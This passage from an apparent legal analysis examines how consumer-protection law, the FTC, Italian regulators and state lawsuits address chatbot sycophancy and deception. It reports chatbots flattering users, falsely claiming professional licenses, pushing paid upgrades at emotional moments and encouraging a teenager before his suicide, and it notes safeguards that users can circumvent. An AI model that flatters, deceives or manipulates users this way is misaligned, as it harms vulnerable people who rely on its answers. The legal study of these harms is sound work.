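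Khan and Pozen also worried that a mild duty would reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models. Supporters reply that a legislature can do both, and SB 624 combines a duty of loyalty with licensing. So far, specific rules seem to have displaced loyalty duties more than the reverse. Virginia's bill lost its general duty and kept its particular requirements, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS. Khan and Pozen's concern could still prove right inside companies. Lange warns that a developer might set up a few review procedures, declare itself loyal and leave its business model unchanged.

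### Whether terms of service can remove the duty

Chatbot companies commonly state in their terms that they do not provide medical advice. Under SB 624, users could not waive their rights by agreement, but the drafting is ambiguous. Under one clause, the duties between company and user "shall be established through a terms of service agreement", so an operator might claim that its own contract determines the extent of those duties. The ban on waivers covers rights "provided for in this subsection", but that subsection grants none. A court would probably read the ban more generously. The Virginia General Assembly substitute was clearer because it protected every right in the chapter. It also voided clauses that forced users into private arbitration.

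If the duty came from the courts instead, the company's terms would be evidence of what it had undertaken. Marks argues that standard terms should not release a company that has cultivated a fiduciary's level of trust, and Lange notes that fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking even where the contract denies it. Delaware, however, lets the members of a limited liability company remove fiduciary duties in their agreement. Those members are usually business people who can negotiate, whereas an app's users must accept the terms or go without.

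A disclaimer should count for more if it changes what a user reasonably expects. A sentence in terms of service she never read does little to correct the impression given by an app that promises to be "always on your side". If she asked about her medication and the chatbot replied that it could not judge this and that she should call her prescriber, she would have much less reason to rely on it, and the reply would also be good advice. A generic notice might weaken her legal claim without making her any less likely to follow what the chatbot tells her.

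### Product liability instead of loyalty

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is model legislation for any state, written for three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Its premise is that "chatbots are products, not people", and it does not depend on trust. A company would be liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if it had taken "all reasonable care".

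An injured user would not have to prove that she had a special relationship with the company, that it had a conflict of interest or that it knew its model was too agreeable, but she would have to show that the chatbot caused her injury. The woman in the medication example would need evidence that she would have resumed treatment if the chatbot had answered differently, and that treatment would have prevented her relapse. The bill does not define "injury", so a court would have to decide whether it includes distress or dependence without a diagnosed illness.

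Some of the bill's other rules concern truthfulness. A chatbot could not imply that its output was equivalent to a licensed professional's, or that conversations were confidential. Users would see a notice that they were talking to a chatbot. It would appear before the chatbot produced anything, every hour after that, and whenever they asked. A user could recover $5,000 in total for violations of these rules, or her actual losses if greater. Companies would also have to test for risks every month, using measures set by the attorney general or another agency. Those measures could include sycophancy.

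A duty of loyalty and product liability apply at different times. Under Lange's theory, a company is disloyal as soon as its interest in engagement distorts the model, before anyone is hurt. The liability clause in Winters and colleagues' model bill applies only after an injury, but a user can win without proving what went on inside the company. A legislature could adopt both, and the bill expressly preserves other legal claims.

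Strict liability would not necessarily make chatbots more candid. The clause treats an injury caused by flattery the same as one caused by an accurate but painful answer. If a chatbot correctly told a user that her drinking had harmed her children, and she hurt herself that night, the company could be liable. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss such subjects, which would prevent some dangerous advice but also leave users without facts they need.

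## The complaints against Replika and the law of deceptive marketing

A duty of loyalty would require a new statute or a court willing to recognize one, but the federal ban on deceptive marketing already applies to companion apps. On January 28, 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce that ban against Luka, which makes Replika. Italy had acted against Luka two years earlier, on different legal grounds.

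### The allegations

The Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode filed a 67-page complaint about Luka's advertising and the design of its app. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the ads promise vulnerable people therapeutic benefits that no clinical study has confirmed, and some make unsupported claims about learning languages and managing money. The groups allege that Luka misstates scientific research and publishes testimonials from invented users, attaching real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. They also say that several ads target teenagers, although the app is supposed to be for adults.

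The complaint also covers what happens inside the app. In one example from *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who taps on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. The groups say the chatbot also promotes upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments, and they argue that its humanlike features deceive people into unhealthy attachments. Replika chatbots invent life stories and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and memories, and the company boasts in its ads that users forget they are talking to an AI. Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

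Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency does not have to act, and the FTC Act gives private groups no right to sue. *Replika Controversy 2026*, a blog post by a Replika user, reports that the FTC had announced no action against Luka by March 2026 (Alex, 2026). FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency may have looked into the complaint without announcing it.

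Chow doubted that the agency would be receptive. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman that month, had written in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That objection applies to the theory about unhealthy attachment but not to the allegation about fake testimonials.

### The three parts of the deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress. A company's representation, omission or practice is unlawful if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The agency does not have to show that anyone was deceived.

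The fake testimonials are the simplest example of a misleading representation or omission. A testimonial implies that a real customer wrote it, so an invented one is false even if the app works. A separate FTC rule has banned fake testimonials since October 2024 and lets the agency seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

Omissions are harder to challenge. A company must disclose a fact if withholding it would make one of the company's claims misleading or leave consumers with a reasonable but false expectation. But the policy statement says, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." It cites a decision in which the FTC declined to require nutrition information in food advertisements because the need for disclosure depended on what each advertisement claimed. An operator that says nothing about its chatbot's honesty might therefore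 be able to withhold its sycophancy tests. The operator in the medication example has less room to withhold them because it promises to be "always on your side".

A company is not responsible for every foolish reading of its ads, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a company aims its ads at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand them. People with a terminal illness, for instance, may be especially ready to believe in a cure.

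*Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (2024) reports that Luka has marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares". Luka could call this puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. In a hypothetical survey of lonely people, whom the ads seem to address, 80% might read the slogan as puffery while 20% might think it means that the company looks after users' well-being. The FTC could still bring a case, because misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. It would have to show that the 20% were wrong, and upgrade offers timed for emotional moments would be good evidence.

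The broader claim that humanlike design is itself deceptive is weaker. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) calls the design of AI companions "inherently deceptive". In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out that a language model seems human largely because it uses human language, even when nobody designed it to. They also think a companion needs some humanlike qualities to be useful. If the law treated those qualities as deceptive, it would come close to banning the product. Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, took a narrower position in *Succor borne every minute*. He reminded companies that their AI girlfriends are "neither girls nor friends" and warned them not to misrepresent their products.

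A fact is material if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health are material, so it would not need a survey to show that people care whether Replika has therapeutic benefits. It also presumes that an omitted fact is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need it to evaluate the product. An operator that found in tests that its model endorses emotional users' mistakes would have difficulty arguing that customers had no use for that information.

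Another part of the policy statement might help Luka. The FTC is cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. A companion app is fairly cheap and its customers renew regularly. But they cannot easily judge its advice, and since people tend to prefer sycophantic replies, the defect that the FTC would want to correct may be what brings customers back.

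Disclaimers might not help Luka much either. Under the policy statement, fine print may fail to correct a misleading headline, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. If an ad promised therapy, a notice inside the app that Replika is not a therapist would not necessarily cure the deception.

### Upgrade offers and unfair practices

The deception test does not fit the upgrade offers well. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika user reviews, found that some reviewers saw the chatbot's affection as a trick to sell them the premium plan. Those reviewers had a real grievance, but they had seen through the trick by the time they wrote. Alex considers blurred previews ordinary marketing for an app with a free version, and objects more strongly to sales messages during emotional conversations.

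The FTC Act also bans unfair practices, which need not mislead anyone. The agency must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits do not outweigh the harm. Under FTC policy, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case about the upgrade offers would therefore be stronger if it focused on the money users spent under pressure.

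### Evidence for health claims

The FTC treats a factual claim about a product as an implied promise that the seller already has a reasonable basis for it. An ad can therefore be deceptive even if nobody has proved it false. For health claims, the agency expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, which generally means controlled trials in people. If an ad says a study proves something, the seller must have a study that proves it. The FTC's *TruHeight Complaint* challenged a company's claim that clinical tests had proved its products made children and teenagers taller.

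This rule makes the health claims one of the strongest parts of the complaint against Luka. The FTC would have to prove only that Luka advertised a benefit without adequate evidence, not that Replika fails to help people. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* discusses a Stanford survey in which several users credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Such a survey can't show how those people would have fared without the app, and it leaves out people who felt worse and stopped using it. Luka also couldn't rely on the Therabot trial, because it tested a different chatbot.

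The evidence an operator needs depends on what the operator claims. De Freitas and colleagues' earlier research might support a modest claim that talking to a companion chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, but it would not support a claim to treat depression. Encode says Replika promises to cure users' loneliness and "treat their mental illness", but that is Encode's summary, and the FTC would have to examine the wording and overall impression of each ad.

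### The "robot lawyer" that nobody tested

The FTC has already enforced this rule against a chatbot company. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a feature for people who wanted to sue over an assault. The feature asked for a short phrase about the incident, gave the same irrelevant response to anything the customer added, and produced a half-page letter demanding money. The company had not tested whether its legal features worked as well as a human lawyer, and no lawyers checked their quality.

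DoNotPay also told customers on its website that it "has your best interests at heart", a claim much like "always on your side". The FTC quoted the sentence but did not base a charge on it. Its first charge concerned the more specific claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, which DoNotPay could have tested.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company settled without admitting or denying the charges. According to the FTC, all five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for the order. The agency's change of leadership may therefore matter less for untested performance claims than for theories about emotional manipulation.

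The order bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a professional unless it has reliable evidence of a kind the profession accepts. The professional services it lists include psychological ones. The order binds only DoNotPay, but an operator that advertised its chatbot as equal to a therapist without testing it could expect similar treatment.

The order also requires the company to keep, for five years, any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its claims. A similar requirement would stop a companion app's operator from discarding unfavorable sycophancy tests. However, the ban on unsupported claims applies only to advertising, promoting and selling the service, so DoNotPay can keep producing poor legal letters as long as it does not exaggerate their quality.

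### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC began a study of companion chatbots, focusing on how they affect children. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond.

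The FTC resolution behind the orders covers how the companies test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users about their products' abilities and possible negative effects. The answers could therefore reveal whether a company knew about a problem it did not disclose. But the FTC used a power meant for general studies, which it says "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". It can publish confidential answers only in aggregate, so the public might never learn which company had which test results.

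The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. (Ferguson's remark about emotional responses comes from his partial dissent to the report on that study.) EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) reports that the agency referred a complaint about Snap, one of the seven companies, to the Justice Department in January 2025. The agency cited risks to children from Snap's My AI chatbot but gave no details.

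### Italy's block and fine

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because Replika did not check users' ages and gave replies unsuitable for children. The Garante also reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify using minors' data, because minors cannot make such a contract under Italian law.

Luka then removed the chatbot's romantic and sexual features without warning users, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). People on Replika's Reddit forum wrote that their companions had been "lobotomized". The update led to the rise in mental health posts that Lange cites. The order was meant to protect children and personal data, but Luka's response also hurt adults who had grown attached to the old version. A regulator that orders a company to make its chatbot less agreeable should expect similar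 distress and require the company to warn users in advance.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for three violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law:

- Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for each way it used personal data.
- Its privacy notice did not explain that use adequately.
- It had no effective age checks, although it said the service was not for minors.

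The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains its model.

None of these violations depended on whether Replika's ads or replies were true. But the GDPR's rule on privacy notices does impose a kind of candor. A company must tell people why it uses their data and on what legal basis, even if they do not ask and the company has said nothing misleading. The FTC's rule on omissions does not go that far. The GDPR's notice rules cover only personal data, but a similar European rule about chatbot testing could require operators to publish their sycophancy results whatever their ads said.

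### DeepSeek's warnings about false output

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has dealt more directly with accuracy. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a general-purpose chatbot. It suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, meaning inaccurate, misleading or invented output. Under the authority's legal theory, customers who did not know about this risk could not make an informed decision about using the service.

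In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law. The case still shows that a regulator can treat a chatbot's tendency to make errors as a material fact about the product, without proving that a particular answer harmed anyone.

Such a warning would do little for the woman in the medication example, because it would not disclose the specific tendency that the operator had found in its own tests. The SEC rejects similarly vague disclosures from investment advisers.

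### The EU's duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks directly to people to tell them clearly, by the first interaction at the latest, that it is an AI system. The provider does not have to do so if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and that the European Commission has published guidelines on how to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

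The exception for obvious cases could apply to companion apps. A company that markets its app as "the AI companion who cares" has arguably told customers that they will be talking to an AI, even if the chatbot later claims to have had a childhood. The article also has no requirements about accuracy, flattery or commercial motives. Some American states have disclosure laws for companion chatbots, and several require more than the article does.

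Another part of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Teo and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to companion chatbots. Users can become vulnerable through months of conversation, whereas the law is generally written as if regulators can identify vulnerable groups in advance. Harm that builds up gradually is also hard to attribute to a particular technique or intention.

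### From advertisements to replies

Marketing law works best on statements that a company writes and approves itself. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, defended the app in 2024 by saying that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat. That may be a reasonable response to a complaint about an unexpected reply, but not to one about an invented testimonial.

A regulator can still argue that some replies are representations by the company, most easily when they are about the service itself. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* asked for an investigation of chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that claimed to have professional licenses and to keep conversations confidential. One test chatbot claimed to be licensed even though its creators had designed it to be unlicensed, according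 to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. A false promise of confidentiality misleads customers about the service whether it appears in an ad or a chat. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* likewise held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said about the airline's own fares.

Replies that persuade someone to pay or to keep using a chatbot are also fairly close to marketing. If a chatbot says it will suffer unless the user upgrades, the statement is false and is meant to influence a purchase.

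The reply about bipolar medication is much further from deceptive marketing, because it misled the woman about her illness rather than the app and affected what she did with her medicine rather than her subscription. The FTC's 1983 policy statement says that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, so the FTC could argue that an app sold for emotional support is unfit if it endorses dangerous decisions. It could also argue that "always on your side" was misleading because the operator knew what its tests had shown. States suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's agreeableness are now making this second kind of argument.

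Even if the FTC won a case over the slogan, an order like DoNotPay's would govern only what the operator claimed about its app. The operator could comply by dropping the slogan without changing the model.

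## State lawsuits that treat ChatGPT's agreeableness as deception

Since June 2026, at least eleven states have sued OpenAI, and many of their attorneys general want courts to change how ChatGPT behaves as well as how OpenAI advertises it. Florida and eight other states argue that OpenAI built a chatbot that wins people's trust by agreeing with them, while advertising it as safe and reliable.

### Florida's complaint

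Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. Its complaint names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which also bans "unconscionable" business practices. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

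The state says OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as capable of nearly anything. Separate advertising campaigns showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Social media posts encouraged people to use it to manage their health care, and one assured parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". In August 2025 Altman called GPT-5 a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the complaint, the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

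To show that ChatGPT is often wrong, Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about the news. It also points to wrong tax advice and to lawyers courts fined for citing cases ChatGPT had invented. In a medical study, people who consulted AI did no better at identifying an illness than people who relied on themselves. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

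All this is evidence of error rather than flattery. To show flattery, Florida relies partly on a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, since the correct answer to many questions is yes. Comparing a model's answers when a user does and doesn't state a mistaken belief, as researchers have done, would be better evidence.

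Allan Brooks's story is more persuasive. Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which told him he had broken modern cryptography. It also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory fully, and he bought one. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, it replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

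Florida wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead. Florida also wants a permanent order forbidding OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn users about them.

### The October lawsuits and OpenAI's response

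On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, but they also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The states rely on different statutes. Nebraska uses two consumer protection laws and a law on designing online services for children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026).

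These states connect ChatGPT's agreeableness to deception through trust. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Iowa's petition accuses the chatbot of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable.

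The deception argument depends on what a user infers from a warm reply. If a chatbot seems to understand her and care about her, she may give its medical advice more weight than a page she found through a search. Her extra trust is misplaced if the company's training made the chatbot sound caring but also made it less accurate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the critical one, which supports part of this argument. But according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite sycophancy mainly to show that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. That claim fits the ban on unfair practices better than the ban on deceptive ones.

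Other governments have also sued. Kentucky brought the first state case over a chatbot earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, and its complaint focuses more on humanlike design. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its consumer protection laws (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

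OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit, according to Quartz (2026). It answered the October suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and the version for teenagers it introduced in August. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. These answers concern children's safety and do not address the charge that ChatGPT tells adults what they want to hear. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of the states' claims.

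The states could win by showing that OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT, that it hid a defect it knew about, or that ChatGPT's own replies are deceptive acts. Each theory would require different evidence and lead to a different kind of court order.

### Claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable

A case about misdescription would resemble the FTC's case against DoNotPay. OpenAI's natural defense is puffery, which is more convincing for some of its statements than for others:

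| OpenAI's statement | Florida's evidence against it | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI allegedly promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1–2%, and tested GPT-4o for only a week | Weak alone, because a mission is an aim, but stronger alongside a broken promise |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not verify ages, and parental controls work only if a family links its accounts | Fairly strong, because the statement describes how the product works |
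| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Errors in law, tax and medicine | Uncertain; it sounds like a boast, but so did "the world's first robot lawyer" |
| ChatGPT agent "surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | No contrary test | Weak, although a test could settle it |

Florida's evidence also has a timing problem. Brooks and several of the people who died were using GPT-4o, according to the complaint, but Altman's remark about experts was about GPT-5, and the farming campaign began in 2026. The state would need to show that the later models have the same faults, or find earlier advertisements that made the same promises.

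The complaint also has a long section on Altman's alleged dishonesty toward colleagues and directors. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being candid with it, though he returned within days. If true, the allegations might help explain why the company released products before its safety staff were ready. They do not show that a consumer was misled, since directors and customers are told different things.

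### A defect that OpenAI knew about

Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". It applies this to the model that Brooks and Adam Raine used. Raine was a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. But OpenAI was describing its update of late April 2025, and Raine had died by April 15, so the admission is not evidence of what OpenAI knew about the version he used.

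Florida's complaint does not use OpenAI's fuller account of the update, which would serve the state's case better. In that account, OpenAI admits that staff had already been discussing sycophancy. This suggests that the company knew of the risk before the update, but it does not show how often the model misled people.

On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has posted, cites news coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut in which ChatGPT was believed to have played a part. The states can rely on this warning in cases about later conduct, because a company that received it would struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem.

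The states may also obtain OpenAI's internal documents. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). If its records include tests like those in the medication example, the states could argue that OpenAI knew how often ChatGPT endorsed users' mistakes and did not tell users.

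OpenAI can reply that it hid nothing, since it published two accounts of the sycophancy problem in spring 2025. Altman also told Politico that society should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Iowa's attorney general quoted that remark when announcing her suit, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. But a company blog reaches few ChatGPT users, and someone who has seen only the advertisements would learn nothing about sycophancy.

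Florida has not framed this claim very well. Its deception count alleges that OpenAI gave false assurances about safety, abilities and testing, used humanlike language, and failed to warn of dangers including self-harm, addiction, cognitive decline and violence. Sycophancy appears only in the factual background that the count incorporates. A judge could treat it as one of the unnamed "dangers", but the state would have a stronger claim if it amended the complaint to say so.

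Even so, the claim about a hidden defect comes closest to a duty of candor, because it would require OpenAI to volunteer an unwelcome fact that customers had not asked about and could not easily discover. But that fact would concern the product, as in the SEC's rules for investment advisers, so the woman in the medication example would still not hear about the risk of relapse.

### ChatGPT's replies as deceptive acts

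Florida also alleges that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. This theory is as overbroad here as in the complaint against Replika. Kentucky has a better target for this argument, because Character.AI offers invented personalities on purpose. Its maker can't easily say that these personalities seem human only because language models are trained on human writing. But a user who picks a fictional character from a menu has some idea that the personality is invented.

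The sale to Brooks is a better example of a deceptive reply. ChatGPT made a false statement about his discovery and told him to upgrade, which earned OpenAI a subscription. Consumer protection law would clearly apply to a salesperson who did that. Florida mentions the episode but doesn't list it as a deceptive act, perhaps because Brooks lives in Canada.

Florida's statute might cover chatbot replies that don't promote a product. It defines trade or commerce to include "providing" a service, not just advertising one, and the state argues that people who use ChatGPT free of charge give their data in exchange. On that reading, telling a user that she was right to stop her medication would be a misleading statement made in the course of business. It might not matter that the statement was about her illness rather than the app.

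If every misleading reply were a deceptive act, a wrong cooking time could count as one, and each violation could carry a penalty. A court would probably look for a limit, such as covering only serious errors of a kind that the company knew its model was prone to make. The state would then have to prove what the company knew, much as it would in a claim about a hidden defect. The state would gain a remedy for what ChatGPT told people about their own lives, but the chatbot would have to volunteer a fact only when omitting it made the reply misleading.

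### Disclaimers, reliance and the user's own prompts

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI will presumably argue that nobody who has seen this notice could reasonably believe ChatGPT is always right. Florida's complaint avoids the notice by focusing on advertisements that don't include one. Under the FTC's policy, which Florida's courts must give great weight, a later disclosure does not necessarily cure a misleading first contact. The state also attacks the terms of use, arguing that customers must take or leave them and that they don't give customers a reasonable opportunity to understand how ChatGPT works.

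The notice answers the charge that ChatGPT is unreliable better than the charge that it is sycophantic. It warns users that errors occur, but not that the errors tend to favor what users already believe. People are most likely to check an answer that surprises them, and a sycophantic answer rarely does. The woman in the medication example felt wonderful and the reply supported her decision, so she had little reason to seek a second opinion.

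Reliance matters much more to the fraud count than to the consumer protection counts. To prove fraud, Florida has to show that people relied on what OpenAI said. It alleges that consumers did, but does not identify anyone in Florida who read the post about keeping teenagers safe and acted on it. Many parents probably allowed ChatGPT because their children's friends were using it. To prove a deceptive practice, Florida only has to show that a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled. A lack of reliance could therefore defeat the fraud count and reduce the damages, but Florida could still obtain penalties or an injunction.

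OpenAI can also argue that users steer the conversation. Someone who asks for a story about a secret code will get one, and the complaints themselves describe some of ChatGPT's safeguards as easy to circumvent, which users usually have to do deliberately. Florida answers that ChatGPT went beyond what people asked. It alleges that ChatGPT offered Raine information that would help him die, and that when Brooks asked whether his discovery was real, ChatGPT assured him it was. Brooks was trying to find out the truth, so it is hard to describe his question as an attempt to manipulate the chatbot.

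A sycophantic model's defect is that it gives wrong answers because users suggest them, so a company cannot easily defend itself by blaming the user's suggestion. That defense should succeed when the user knowingly asked for fiction or worked around a safeguard. It is much weaker when she sincerely stated a mistaken belief, as people often do when they ask for advice.

### How an order or settlement could require accuracy

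The states do not need a new statute to impose a duty of accuracy on OpenAI, because a judge can order the company to stop the deceptive practice if they win. However, Florida's request for an order against misrepresenting risks is very broad, and courts are often reluctant to issue injunctions that do little more than require a defendant to obey the law. The October suits also ask for changes to how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who ordered such changes would have to specify them and connect them to the violation the state had proved.

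A settlement can go further because the company agrees to it. For example, OpenAI could agree to test each new model for sycophancy by asking it questions with and without a user's mistaken belief added, and to release the model only if the added belief raised its error rate by no more than five percentage points. Under this hypothetical term, a model that got 10% of the questions wrong without the belief and 22% wrong with it would fail, because its error rate rose by 12 points, and OpenAI would have to retrain it. Such a term would regulate the replies themselves, which the DoNotPay order did not.

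If a judge approved the settlement as a court order, a state could ask for penalties whenever OpenAI broke it. The state would only have to prove that the model had failed the agreed test, without arguing again about whether sycophancy is deceptive. An injured user would usually have no right to enforce the order, although the published test results might help in their own lawsuit.

OpenAI has strong reasons to consider settling. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one willful violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. If it instead counted 20 deceptive advertisements separately, the maximum would be $200,000. OpenAI would face that risk in many courts at once. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) unofficially counted about 80 injury and state lawsuits against the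 company in October.

Meta's settlement in August 2026 is the obvious precedent. Levy reports that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and resolving claims by nearly every state. The measures did not bind other companies, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has already said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

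If OpenAI had to make ChatGPT less agreeable, it would have good reason to want the same rules for its competitors, because users who preferred flattery could switch to them. The states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so a settlement with OpenAI could protect many people. But it would not apply to Replika or Character.AI, whose users are more likely to have come for a relationship.

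## Garcia v. Character Technologies and private suits over what chatbots say

Injured users and their families can also sue chatbot companies. The most important ruling in such a suit came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of a mother's claims go ahead in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

### The claims over Sewell Setzer's death

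Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. At the time, app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and over. According to Garcia's complaint, he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he could "come home" to her right away. The character encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

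Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's model. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. Conway took the allegations as true at that stage, as the court did in *Moore*, so she did not decide that the app had harmed anyone. She ruled on the main claims as follows:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Survived | The app is a product so far as the claim concerns its design |
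| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger |
| Deceptive practices | Survived | Characters insisted they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
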